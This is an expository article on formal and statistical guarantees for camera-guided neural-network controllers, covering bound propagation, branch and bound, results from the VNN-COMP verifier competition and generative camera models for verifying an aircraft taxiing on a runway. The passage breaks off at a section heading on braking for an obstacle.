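# Provable guarantees for neural-network controllers in vision-based navigation and grasping

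## What a guarantee for a camera-guided robot would say

A neural-network controller, which roboticists call a policy, is a function learned from data that turns a robot's sensor readings into actions. When the sensor is a camera or a depth camera (one that records the distance to each point in view), each reading is an image made of thousands of numbers, but the task needs only a little of the information in them, such as the line of a wall or the rim of a cup. Engineers train such policies for driving, drone flight, indoor navigation and grasping.

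Researchers usually judge a policy by running it many times and counting the failures. That count alone does not show what the policy will do in situations nobody tried, so they have looked for mathematical guarantees in two older fields. Formal verification, which first succeeded with digital circuits and software, checks every possible behaviour of a model. Statistical learning theory bounds how often a learned function errs on new cases from the same source as its training data.

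### Two robots and one loop

A wheeled robot may have to cross a home it has never entered, steering by a camera on its front. A robot arm may have to lift an object it has never handled, such as a mug of unfamiliar shape and mass, using a depth image of the table. In *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020) asked how anyone could guarantee that a trained policy will work in such cases.

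The same three equations describe both robots. In slightly altered notation, they are the ones that Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, used:

o(t) = g(x(t); E)

u(t) = π(o(t))

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t); E)

Here t counts time steps. The state x(t) holds the physical quantities that change during a run, such as the wheeled robot's position and heading, or the arm's joint angles and the mug's position. The environment E is everything outside the robot that affects the run, such as the floor plan, furniture and lighting for the wheeled robot, or the mug's shape, mass and surface for the arm. The sensor map g produces the observation o(t), a single camera frame or depth image. The policy π turns that observation into an action u(t), and the dynamics f give the next state.

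The environment affects both the camera image, through g, and the physical dynamics, through f. For example, a full mug and an empty one may give the same depth image but behave differently in the gripper.

Substituting the first two equations into the third gives the closed loop in one line:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(g(x(t); E)); E)

Each action changes the state, which changes the next image. A small error in reading one frame can turn the robot towards a view on which the policy performs worse, so checking the policy one image at a time does not verify the whole run. Some tasks need only one pass through this loop, as when an arm takes a single depth image, chooses a grasp and carries it out without taking another.

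A cost C(π; E) between 0 and 1 summarises the run over T steps. The simplest choice is 1 for a collision or a dropped mug and 0 for success, which makes the average cost over many environments the failure rate. A graded cost also works, because no cost is negative and the average is therefore at least the share of runs with cost 1. An upper bound on the average thus also limits how often the worst outcomes occur. Majumdar and colleagues include the starting position and every other source of randomness in E, so π and E together determine the whole run. The same equations apply to a policy with memory if o(t) stands for the history of readings.

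### A guarantee for every case in a set

A worst-case guarantee begins with a set M of environments that somebody has described mathematically, and a set B of bad states, such as contact with a wall. It is a proof that

for every E in M, and for every t from 0 to T, x(t) is not in B.

A robot that never moves would satisfy this formula. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) therefore adds a second requirement, that from every starting state the robot reaches a set of goal states at some time t.

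With made-up figures, the worst-case guarantee for the wheeled robot might be: "In every straight corridor between 1.8 and 2.4 metres wide, from every start within 10 centimetres of the centre line and under every light level in a given range, the robot reaches the far door within a minute and never touches a wall." For the arm, it might be: "The arm lifts, without dropping it, every upright cylindrical mug that is between 6 and 10 centimetres across, weighs under 400 grams and stands anywhere in a marked square."

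Testing cannot prove such a guarantee, because M contains infinitely many environments. A verifier, the program that searches for the proof, works with sets instead. The reachable set at time t is the set of all states x(t) that the closed loop can arrive at as E ranges over M, and the robot is safe if that set never overlaps B. Chen and Sankaranarayanan note in *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* that whether a system can reach an unsafe state is undecidable for all but the simplest classes of systems that mix continuous motion with switching. Verifiers usually compute an over-approximation instead, a larger and simpler set that is certain to contain the true one. A common way to build it is interval propagation, which pushes a range of inputs through a network to get a range of outputs.

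Suppose the corridor is 2 metres wide, the robot's centre must stay between 0.3 and 1.7 metres from the left wall, and the positions it can actually reach run from 0.5 to 1.5 metres. A verifier that computes a range of 0.4 to 1.6 metres has proved safety, because that range contains every reachable position and stays within the limits. A computed range of 0.2 to 1.8 metres would not prove safety, even though the robot is just as safe. It crosses the limits only because it is too wide, and as Chen and Sankaranarayanan point out, it cannot supply a real run that ends in a collision. The excess width also tends to grow over a run, because each step starts from the set computed at the previous one.

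The usual terms for this come from work on single networks, where the property to prove is that every input in one set gives an output in another. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) calls a verifier sound if it reports that a property holds only when the property does hold. A complete verifier, in addition, never answers "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist. Over-approximation keeps soundness and gives up completeness. This suits safety work because an "unknown" only wastes computing time, whereas a false "holds" could put an unsafe robot into a building. Soundness covers only the verifier's reasoning, so a proof based on the wrong floor plan may not hold in the real building.

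### A guarantee on the average

A statistical guarantee needs no description of the possible buildings or mugs. It assumes that there is some distribution D from which environments come, and that somebody has collected a sample E₁, …, E_N from it. Majumdar and colleagues are explicit that they know neither D nor the full range of environments. They require only that one can find the policy's cost in each sampled environment, by simulation or by running the robot. From these costs one computes a number c such that

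with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of E₁, …, E_N, the average of C(π; E) over new environments E from D is at most c.

A guarantee for the wheeled robot, again with made-up figures, could read, "Unless the sampled buildings were misleading, which had at most a 1 percent chance of happening, the robot fails in at most 12 percent of buildings from the same source." One for the arm could read, "Unless the sampled mugs were misleading, which also had at most a 1 percent chance of happening, the arm drops or misses at most 20 percent of mugs from the same source." The PAC-Bayes bound is a way to compute c even when the sampled environments were also used to choose the policy. It applies to a policy picked at random from a distribution, so the average is taken over policies as well as environments.

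The 12 percent concerns the robot, while the 1 percent, the confidence parameter δ, concerns the sample of buildings. By bad luck, the collected buildings might all have been easy ones, and c would then be too low. If a hundred teams each collected their own buildings and computed a bound with δ = 0.01, we would expect about one false bound at most. In *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025) concede that one may reasonably object to these two "layers" of probability when conventional control theory offers certainty, but they add that this certainty depends on an accurate model.

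The calculation requires the sampled environments to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means that every sampled building, and every building in which the robot will later work, comes from the same distribution D. A sample of offices therefore gives no bound for hospitals. "Independent" means that one draw carries no information about the next. Fifty floors of one tower, all with the same plan, are much closer to one draw than to fifty, and a thousand runs through a single building still sample only one building. The whole family of methods shares this assumption. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) compares three of them, and all three rely on it.

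### Why neither guarantee implies the other

The worst-case formula applies to every E in M, a set that an engineer wrote down. The statistical formula averages over E drawn from D, the distribution that occurs in the world, which nobody has written down. Neither formula relates M to D.

If half of the buildings in D have doors that open into the corridor and M contains no such doors, the proof about straight corridors does not cover those buildings, and the failure rate could be 50 percent even if the proof is correct. Calculating a failure rate from the proof requires knowing how much of D falls inside M, and the proof does not contain that information.

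Suppose the robot drives into every glass door, and 5 percent of buildings have them. The bound of 12 percent is still true, but an owner whose building has glass doors has a robot that crashes on every visit. A smaller bound means that fewer owners can be in this position, but it guarantees that none are only in special cases, such as when D is a short list of buildings that each have a probability above the bound. Random runs can easily miss rare behaviour. Chen and Sankaranarayanan give a small example of a system with four modes of operation in which only 6 of 5,000 randomly started runs ever enter one particular mode.

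One might hope that a smoothness assumption would close this gap, since a robot that is safe almost everywhere should be nearly safe everywhere. The 2025 paper by Dietrich and colleagues contains a lemma that shows how little the assumption buys. Let d numbers describe each case, spread evenly over a ball of radius 1, and let h measure how far a case goes past the safety limit, with h above zero for a violation. Assume that h changes by at most L per unit of distance. A cone-shaped h that is positive only within radius r of the centre has height L·r, and the ball of radius r takes up a fraction r^d of the whole. If violations have probability ε, then r^d = ε, and the worst violation is

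L · ε^(1/d).

With ε = 0.01 and d = 2, the bound on the worst violation is a tenth of L. With d = 6 it is almost half of L, although violations are just as rare. Because ε shrinks at best in inverse proportion to the number of samples, forcing the worst violation below a level γ takes at least (L/γ)^d samples. If L/γ is 10 and each case is described by six numbers (d = 6), that is a million samples. Describing a furnished building takes far more than six numbers.

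### Two exact numbers against 3,072 pixel values

Formal verification was already making progress on neural-network controllers that read the state directly. The camera is what upsets it, and a braking problem that Akinwande and colleagues study shows why. A vehicle approaches a stationary obstacle. The state is two numbers, the distance d in metres and the speed v in metres per second, and the action is a braking command u between 0 and 1. Over one step of 0.05 seconds,

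next d = d − 0.05 v

next v = v − 0.05 (2.53 + 5.40 u)

Suppose first that the controller reads d and v exactly. A range of inputs is then easy to specify, for example d between 20 and 20.6 and v between 10 and 10.3. If the controller's output over that range lies between 0.4 and 0.6, simple arithmetic gives a next distance between 19.485 and 20.1 metres and a next speed between about 9.71 and 10.07. These new ranges also form a rectangle of states, so the verifier can repeat the step.

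Now suppose the controller gets the distance from a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, each with three colour values, for a total of 3,072 numbers. The vehicle obeys the same two equations as before, but the controller's output over the rectangle depends on which images can occur there.

The size of an image is part of the difficulty. Many verifiers split the input range into cells and treat each separately. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, observe that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Cutting each of two state variables into 100 parts gives 10,000 cells, while cutting each of 3,072 pixel values into just two parts gives 2^3072 cells, a number with 925 digits.

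It is harder to say which images belong in the set. It should contain only those that a camera could take from 20 metres away, in some weather and with the sun at some height. If the set were defined by a range for each pixel, most of the images in it would look like static, and a proof that had to cover them would almost certainly fail. Katz and colleagues face the same problem with an aircraft on a runway, because stating the input set directly would require defining every array of pixels that looks like a runway.

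The missing piece is an equation for g, the map from a physical state to a camera image. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) found no established method for modelling the range of real images a system might encounter. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, likewise start from the premise that no formula for g is available. Simple scenes with known geometry are a partial exception. A graphics simulator can draw an image for any single state, but a verifier has to carry a whole set of states through g at once.

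A worst-case proof for a camera-guided robot therefore needs a camera surrogate, a mathematical or learned model that replaces g. The proof then holds for the robot with the surrogate in place of its camera. A statistical guarantee needs no formula for g, because every sampled run already contains the images that the camera or simulator produced. But it requires a supply of buildings and mugs, and it assumes that the next ones will come from the same source.

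## How a verifier bounds a network's output over a set of images

Even if someone solves the problem of the missing camera equation and gives the verifier a set of images, the verifier still has to work out what the network can output over the whole set, which contains infinitely many images. Most tools start with the simplest kind of set, a box, which gives each pixel a lowest and a highest value and contains every combination of values in between.

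A network with two pixels and two neurons is small enough to work through by hand. Let x₁ and x₂ be the changes in brightness of two pixels from a reference image, each between −1 and 1. Each neuron computes a sum and passes it through a ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₁ = max(0, z₁)

z₂ = x₁ − x₂, h₂ = max(0, z₂)

The output y = h₁ + h₂ is a steering command in degrees, and the verifier must prove that y stays below 2.75 for every image in the box. The property holds because the true maximum of y is 2, but not every method can prove it.

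### From intervals to lines

Interval propagation computes each step's ranges from those of the previous step. Both z₁ and z₂ lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. That upper bound is twice the true maximum. z₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1, and z₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ is −1, so they cannot both reach 2 on the same image. The bound is loose because the intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same pixel.

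Linear bound propagation keeps that information by bounding the output with a formula in the pixels. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain the version that their widely used verifier runs. Sums and multiplications by fixed weights need no approximation, so only the ReLU does. If z ranges from l to u, with l below zero and u above it, then

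αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over that range. If a neuron's range lies entirely on one side of zero, it needs no approximation, because its output is either always 0 or always z.

In the example l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is 0.5z + 1. The method works backwards from the output, replacing each h with its line and then each z with its formula in the pixels:

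y = h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.5(z₁ + z₂) + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The pixel x₂ cancels, and the bound falls from 4 to 3, which removes half of the excess. If the output had subtracted a neuron instead of adding it, the method would have used that neuron's lower line, where the choice of α affects the bound. In this example, α = 0 gives the correct minimum of 0 for y, while α = 1 gives a lower bound of −2. The verifier can search for good slopes automatically.

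In a deeper network, the verifier needs the range of every neuron before it can draw the lines. The simple method that gives the tightest range is to treat that neuron as the output and run the same procedure on it. One backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient during training, so the method works on networks with millions of parameters. However, an upper bound of 3 is too loose to prove that y stays below 2.75.

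### Cutting the problem into pieces

When the bounds are too loose to settle a problem, branch and bound splits it and bounds each part separately. Here, we can split the box at x₁ = 0. In the half where x₁ is positive, both z₁ and z₂ range from −1 to 2, the upper line becomes (2/3)(z + 1), and y is at most (4/3)(x₁ + 1), which is at most 2.67. The same calculation gives an upper bound of 1.33 in the other half. Both bounds are below 2.75, so the property holds over the whole box. Splitting tightens the bounds because a line fits the ReLU more closely over a narrower range.

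Li and colleagues describe a rule of thumb for choosing which input's range to cut. The verifier multiplies each input's slope in the current bound by the width of its range, then cuts the input with the largest product. The bound x₁ + 2 has slope 1 in x₁ and 0 in x₂, so the rule picks x₁. A cut at x₂ = 0 would also have worked here, with a bound of 2.67 in both halves. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of such pieces at once.

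Splitting the input ranges works well for a controller that reads a handful of state variables. A network that reads images has thousands of inputs, so verifiers usually split on its neurons instead. One branch assumes z₁ is positive and the other assumes it is negative, so the ReLU applied to z₁ is exactly linear within each branch.

The same idea gives an exact encoding of the network, called a mixed-integer program because some of its unknowns must be whole numbers. Each undecided neuron gets a switch b, which is 0 or 1, and four constraints:

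h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·b, h ≤ z − l(1 − b).

These constraints force h = z when b = 1 and h = 0 when b = 0. The example has two switches, so there are four cases. The output y is 2x₁ if both neurons are on, x₁ + x₂ if only the first is on, x₁ − x₂ if only the second is on, and 0 if both are off. None of these exceeds 2, so the encoding gives the true maximum. Allowing b to take fractional values as well would give the upper line of the linear method, and solvers commonly start from that easier problem. With n undecided neurons there are up to 2ⁿ cases, but a solver can usually discard many of them in groups.

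Alpha-beta-CROWN first looks for a counterexample, an input that violates the property, by following gradients from many starting points. If it finds none, it tries a single pass of linear bounds and then branch and bound. If the time limit runs out first, it returns "unknown".

### What the hardness result means in practice

Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) note in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. More precisely, deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete. A proposed violation is easy to check, but no known algorithm can always find one, or rule one out, in time polynomial in the network's size.

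This is because a network with a single hidden layer can encode a logic puzzle. Take the clause "a or b or not c", where each letter is 0 for false or 1 for true. The neuron max(0, c − a − b) outputs 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. With one such neuron per clause, and a few more that penalise values between 0 and 1, asking whether the network can reach a particular output is equivalent to asking whether all the clauses can be true at once, which is the standard NP-complete problem 3-SAT.

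So unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, any verifier that always gives an exact answer will be very slow on some networks. The result does not show that the networks engineers train are among them. It also does not apply to a verifier that may answer "unknown", and a single pass of linear bounds takes little compute however hard the exact problem is.

Verifiers can handle even networks built from logic puzzles. The 2025 VNN-COMP, an annual competition for network verifiers, included 100 of these networks, with up to 100 variables each. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that three tools solved all 100 and a fourth solved 59.

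### The 2025 competition

Each case in the competition consisted of a network, a set of inputs, a property and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer and scored nothing for "unknown". The organisers ran seven tools on cloud machines of equal cost and ranked them. Alpha-beta-CROWN came first, followed by NeuralSAT, PyRAT and CORA. The table gives the winner's results on some of the 25 benchmarks.

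| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Cases | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance, no images) | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| MetaRoom (indoor objects, camera moved slightly) | 5,376 | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 100 | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Vision transformers (small photographs) | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
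| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

VGGNet16 was the largest network. The winner settled all 18 of its cases, nnenum 15, PyRAT 14 and NNV one. These cases were easier than the network's size suggests, because the number of pixels that could change varied from one to all 150,528. The largest images had 1.2 million inputs. Alpha-beta-CROWN and PyRAT found counterexamples for all six properties tested on them, so the competition produced no proof for images of that size.

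The type of network can matter more than its size. The vision transformers, which use attention layers to relate distant parts of an image, had at most 76,000 parameters, but the winning tool left 75 of their 200 cases undecided. The transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks excluded cases that simple linear bounds could already prove, so their success rates are a poor guide to how the tools would do on an average photograph. The tools differed widely on TinyImageNet, where alpha-beta-CROWN settled 175 cases, NeuralSAT 153, PyRAT 103, CORA 5 and NNV 1.

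### Wrong proofs

Some of the proofs that verifiers reported were false. The clearest evidence comes from SoundnessBench, a set of 50 cases that the alpha-beta-CROWN team built with hidden counterexamples, so every property in it is false. Alpha-beta-CROWN refuted all 50, but NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 and CORA for 18.

The number of wrong or unsupported answers depends on how strictly the organisers checked counterexamples. Rounding can make the same image give slightly different outputs on different hardware, so a counterexample found on one machine may narrowly fail to violate the property on another. When the organisers allowed no tolerance, they counted 55 such answers from SobolBox, 5 from NeuralSAT and 2 from CORA in the main ranking. With a tolerance of one millionth, the counts were 437 for SobolBox, 20 for CORA, 19 for NNV, 17 for NeuralSAT and 2 for PyRAT. Alpha-beta-CROWN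 had none under either rule. SobolBox's errors are unsurprising because it samples inputs and its developer describes its proofs as unsound.

The strict rule also left contradictory answers unresolved. On the 100 MetaRoom cases, PyRAT reported 97 proofs and three other tools each reported counterexamples in 5, so at least two cases received both a proof and a counterexample. On the 200 CIFAR-100 cases, NNV reported 190 proofs and alpha-beta-CROWN reported 29 counterexamples, so at least 19 cases received both. NNV includes a method based on conformal prediction that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and this may be the cause.

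*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter check on counterexamples, which must now satisfy the input limits exactly. A counterexample whose output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earns points, but the organisers do not use it to mark another tool's proof as wrong. Alpha-beta-CROWN won again. Second place went to vibecheck, which two Stony Brook University researchers created in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

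A theorem that a verification method is sound does not rule out bugs in the program that implements it, and it often does not account for rounding errors. Kaulen and colleagues' longer-term goal is for every tool to output a proof that can be checked separately.

### Verifiers for controllers, and training with their bounds

Control engineers apply the same bounds to the controller and the robot's dynamics together. Li and colleagues treat the combined system as one graph of simple operations, which lets the verifier compute reachable sets step by step.

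Other uses avoid the step-by-step calculation. A Lyapunov function V assigns each state a kind of energy, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If the energy falls at every step, the robot ends up at the target. The proof usually works only within some energy level ρ, and that region is rarely a box, so Li and colleagues state the condition as an alternative. For every state x in a box B,

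either V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(next x) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and next x is in B,

where κ is a positive number that sets how fast the energy must fall. A robot that starts in B with energy below ρ then never leaves that region, however long it runs. The tutorial gives similar conditions for barrier functions, which prove that a system stays inside a safe set, and for contraction, which means that nearby trajectories move closer together.

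A controller can be safe and still defeat the verifier because its bounds are too loose. Certified training addresses this by putting the verifier's bounds into the training loss. Suppose the condition to prove is F(x) > 0. The training program divides the states into boxes and computes a certified lower bound Lᵢ on F in each box i. It then minimises the average of

max(0, −Lᵢ).

Training can adjust the network's weights to improve the bounds because the bounds are differentiable. When a box's bound stays below zero, the program splits the box. Li and colleagues report that this method produced a controller for a model of a quadrotor drone moving in two dimensions that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

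Chaudhury and colleagues included reachable sets in the training loss. They first tested this on a simple wheeled vehicle that had to pass two obstacles and reach a goal, starting from a position uncertain by 0.1 in each direction. With a linear policy, the simulated runs avoided the obstacles but the computed sets did not, so a fast verifier could not prove that the policy was safe. With a small neural network, the computed sets avoided both obstacles for all 24 steps.

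Another test varied only the weight on the volume of the computed sets. Two policies drove the vehicle almost identically, but the one trained with the higher weight had much tighter bounds. When a further loss term encouraged the vehicle to settle near the goal, the set computed for step 23 lay inside the set for step 22, so once the vehicle is in the step 22 set, it can never leave.

Someone still has to run the verifier on the finished network, because a low training loss is not a proof. The controllers in these examples also receive the state directly, without a camera.

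### Why stable pixels do not make a safe robot

Most of the image benchmarks in the competition test robustness to small pixel changes, meaning that the network's label stays the same if every pixel of one reference photograph changes by at most ε. Luo and Liu (2026) observe in *From Decoupled to Coupled* that methods for verifying this property analyse the network in isolation. The property falls short of safety in several ways.

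Robustness requires the output to stay the same, but doesn't require it to be correct or harmless. A policy that always outputs "turn left" is perfectly robust, even though it will soon cause a collision. A steering command that changes by a tenth of a degree fails the requirement, though the change may do no harm.

The box also contains images that turning the camera would not produce. Suppose a dark wall with brightness 50 meets a bright door with brightness 200, on a scale from 0 to 255. If the camera turns enough to shift the picture by one pixel, the pixels along the edge change by 150 levels, whereas the transformer benchmark allowed a change of one level. A box wide enough to include the shifted picture would let each edge pixel vary separately over 150 levels, so it would also contain many pictures in which the edge of the door is a line of random dots.

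MetaRoom comes closer to what a robot needs, because its images come from a simulated camera that moves through a scanned room. For each small movement, it records the lowest and highest value of every pixel and gives the verifier the resulting box. A typical movement was 0.01 mm forwards or backwards, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees either way. At that size, covering one square centimetre of floor and one degree of heading would take about 500 × 500 × 2,000 boxes, or 500 million. The tools solved nearly every case, so they may be able to handle larger movements, but the benchmark does not test them.

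Even a proof for every image the camera could take would still leave the closed loop unchecked.

### Checking keypoints together

Luo and Liu replace the fixed label with a requirement from the task. Their network finds 23 keypoints, such as points on the wings, in a photograph of a parked aircraft. A second program uses all the keypoints together to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the camera (its pose). The task requires this pose to be accurate.

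Earlier methods gave each keypoint its own tolerance, which can rule out errors that would leave the pose acceptable. Suppose the pose depends only on the average of two keypoint errors, and that average may be at most 2 pixels in either direction. If both keypoints have the same tolerance, it can be at most 2 pixels, which rules out errors of 3 and −1 even though their average is only 1. A joint tolerance allows that pair. Luo and Liu set a joint tolerance for all 23 keypoints with a set of linear inequalities, which they derive from the permitted pose error by a linear approximation. Their proof that the keypoint errors satisfy these inequalities is therefore exact, but the step from keypoints to pose is approximate.

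The network takes images of 64 by 64 pixels and has about 657,000 parameters. For each keypoint it produces a heatmap, a grid of scores whose highest value marks the predicted location. The method first computes an over-approximation of all the heatmaps the network can produce from the image set. A mixed-integer program then searches this over-approximation for heatmaps whose highest points break the joint tolerance. If there are none, the network is robust. Otherwise the answer is "unknown", because the network may never produce the heatmaps that the program found.

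Without simplification, this takes one switch for every pixel of every heatmap, about 94,000 in all. The method first discards the pixels that can never hold the highest value, which left about 50 switches on average in the tests with four added objects beside the aircraft.

Luo and Liu also use a different set of images, made by pasting objects such as people and vehicles into a photograph and taking every blend of the original with the altered versions. At the loosest setting, the pose could be wrong by 10 degrees about each axis and by 4, 4 and 20 metres in the three directions.

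With one object that did not cover the aircraft, the joint method verified 199 of 200 photographs at this setting, compared with 95 for the earlier method. With the permitted errors halved, the joint method verified 196 of 198 and the earlier method verified none. At a tenth of the original permitted errors, the joint method verified only 10 of 97, although 86 of the 97 passed a test on 100 random blends. The number that actually stay within the permitted errors is probably between 10 and 86, because random tests can miss failures and loose bounds can prevent the method from verifying photographs that meet the limits.

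Verification was harder when objects covered part of the aircraft. At the loosest setting, the newer method verified 187 of 196 photographs with one object but only 65 of 126 with four, and its average time per photograph rose from 40 seconds to almost four minutes. With four objects, the earlier method took about one minute per photograph but verified only 39 of the 126.

The joint tolerance makes the property more useful, but the set of images is still narrow. Blending the original image with a picture of a person beside the aircraft produces a half-transparent person in the same place. The set includes the person one step to the side only if someone adds that picture too, and it does not include what the camera would see from a new position.

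## Proving safety with a learned model of the camera

Katz and colleagues trained a neural network to generate the image a camera would capture in any given state, then verified a controller on the images the network can generate. The later work in this section builds on their method.

### Joining a generator to the controller

The generator, the network that produces the images, is a function ĝ(x, z), where x is the state and z is a short list of numbers called latent variables. These represent whatever changes the image while the state stays the same, such as the lighting or skid marks on the ground. If z can take any value in a box Z, the controller in state x may receive any image ĝ(x, z) with z in Z.

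Katz and colleagues trained their generator as half of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks compete. The discriminator receives an image and a state, and estimates the probability that the image is real. The generator turns a state and a random z into an image, and training adjusts its weights to raise the discriminator's estimate. Training requires only images labelled with the states they show, and nobody specifies what each latent variable should mean.

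The generator's output has the same format as the controller's input, so the two networks can run as one:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(ĝ(x(t), z(t)))), with z(t) anywhere in Z.

With a learned camera model, the image is an intermediate layer of a larger network whose inputs are the state and the latent variables. The verifier can then divide up the ranges of a few state variables instead of thousands of pixels.

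### An aircraft on a runway

The test case was a simulated Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing. Its state is the distance p from the centre line in metres and the heading error θ in degrees. A perception network estimates both from the image, and a fixed rule turns the estimates into a steering angle of −0.74p − 0.44θ. Katz and colleagues wanted to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards the centre.

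The data were 10,000 flight-simulator images from one 200-metre stretch of runway, each reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. Two latent variables represented the changes along the runway, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view.

Most verifiers of the time worked only on plain networks of fully connected ReLU layers, so the team first trained a convolutional generator and then trained a plain network, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, to copy its images. They also tried training the plain network directly against the discriminator, but that version seemed to draw only the gaps between the dashes. GANs commonly fail in this way, by leaving out some kinds of image. A proof based on that version would not have covered any view of a dash, and the verifier's output would not have shown the omission.

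The proof divides the states into a grid of 128 by 128 cells. For each cell, a branch-and-bound verifier finds the smallest and largest steering angles that any state in the cell can produce with any z. The equations of motion turn these into a rectangle of possible next states, and every cell that the rectangle touches counts as a possible successor. The program marks all cells beyond the runway's edge, then repeatedly marks every cell that has a marked successor until there are no more to mark. An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell can never leave the runway.

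The program marked no positions on the runway where the heading error was reasonably small. The cells it did mark on the runway are near the edges, with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no time to turn. A second calculation started from all positions on the runway with a heading error of up to 10 degrees and tracked which cells the aircraft could reach. This set of cells shrank to a small region around the centre line and stopped changing after 16 seconds. The aircraft therefore reaches that region and stays there.

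These results depend on narrowing the generator's latent range. The generator often produced images with visible defects near the ends of the range, so the team cut the range of each latent variable from ±1 to ±0.8, which removes 36 percent of the latent box.

### Measuring what the generator misses

A generator can draw images that no camera would take. This makes the proof harder, but a finished proof still holds. A generator can also fail to draw images that the camera does take, and then the proof does not cover them. Katz and colleagues devised a recall measure for this more dangerous failure. For an image oᵢ taken in state xᵢ, they compute the distance to the nearest image the generator can draw for that state:

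rᵢ = the minimum of ‖oᵢ − ĝ(xᵢ, z)‖ over all z in Z.

The same kind of verifier that bounds the steering angle can solve this minimisation. The recall at tolerance r is the share of images with rᵢ at most r. The tolerance is needed because a generator will almost never reproduce 128 brightness values exactly.

A distance of 1 corresponds to one pixel changing from white to black, or to all 128 pixels changing by about 9 percent of the brightness range. The copied generator did clearly better by this measure than the one trained directly against the discriminator. In the copied generator's worst match, the line at the runway's edge had a slightly different angle.

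The recall figures have two weaknesses. The team computed them on the training images, so they do not measure how well the generator would do on another runway or in rain. Also, two errors of the same size can affect the controller very differently. A faint change across the whole picture may do nothing, while a change to one pixel of the painted line shifts the estimate of p. As a partial check on this second weakness, the team compared the controller's behaviour on generated and simulator images. Its estimates had similar errors on both, and the paths from nine starting positions looked alike.

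### How small errors grow over a run

The proof also has to hold over many steps. Suppose a robot's signed distance x from a line changes by next x = x + u, and the controller outputs u = −0.5x, so the distance halves at every step. If the robot starts between −1 and 1, it is between −0.5 and 0.5 after one step. A verifier that bounds the action separately computes that u is between −0.5 and 0.5, adds the two ranges and gets −1.5 to 1.5. This range is too wide because it includes cases where the robot is far to the right but the controller steers as if it were far to the left. After ten steps, the robot is within 0.001 of the line, but the computed range extends to about 58 on either side.

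Small cells reduce the overestimate but don't eliminate it. From the cell between 0.9 and 1.0, the robot actually moves to between 0.45 and 0.5. With separate ranges, the verifier computes 0.4 to 0.55. If it then rounds outwards to whole cells of width 0.1, the range becomes 0.4 to 0.6, which is four times too wide. The next step starts from this wider range.

Cai, Fan and Bak (2025) address both sources of excess in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems Using Composition and Unrolling*. They call the loss from separate ranges one-step error and the loss from repeated rounding multi-step error.

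Composition reduces the one-step error by bounding the next state directly as a function of the current state and z, which preserves the link between position and steering. The simplest method adds the equations of motion to the network as a last layer. This failed for the aircraft because the equations contain the tangent of the steering angle, and the verifier's initial rough range for that angle was so wide that the tangent had no finite bound. The team instead used an exact analysis of the network, which describes the outputs as slanted, flat-sided shapes called star sets and records which inputs lead to which outputs. They then replaced the equations of motion with a linear approximation plus a bound on its error.

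Unrolling reduces the multi-step error by rounding less often. If F(x, z) stands for one whole cycle of generator, controller and motion, then two cycles are

x(t+2) = F(F(x(t), z(t)), z(t+1)).

The verifier treats the two cycles as a single network, with a separate set of latent variables for each, and rounds to cells only at the end. It must still check the state after the first cycle, because the aircraft could have left the runway by then and return during the second.

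Starting from one cell of the taxiing problem, the original method gave 55 reachable cells after two steps. Composition cut this to 40, and unrolling two steps cut it to 25. Once the reachable set stopped changing, it contained 661 cells with the original method, 383 with composition and 240 with two-step unrolling. The smaller sets matter most when the safety margin is small. With cells twice as wide and twice as high, only two-step unrolling could still prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. However, the taxiing analysis took 3,955 hours with two-step unrolling, compared with 51 hours with composition alone, according to Cai, Fan and Bak's longer 2024 version of the paper.

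### Braking for an obstacle

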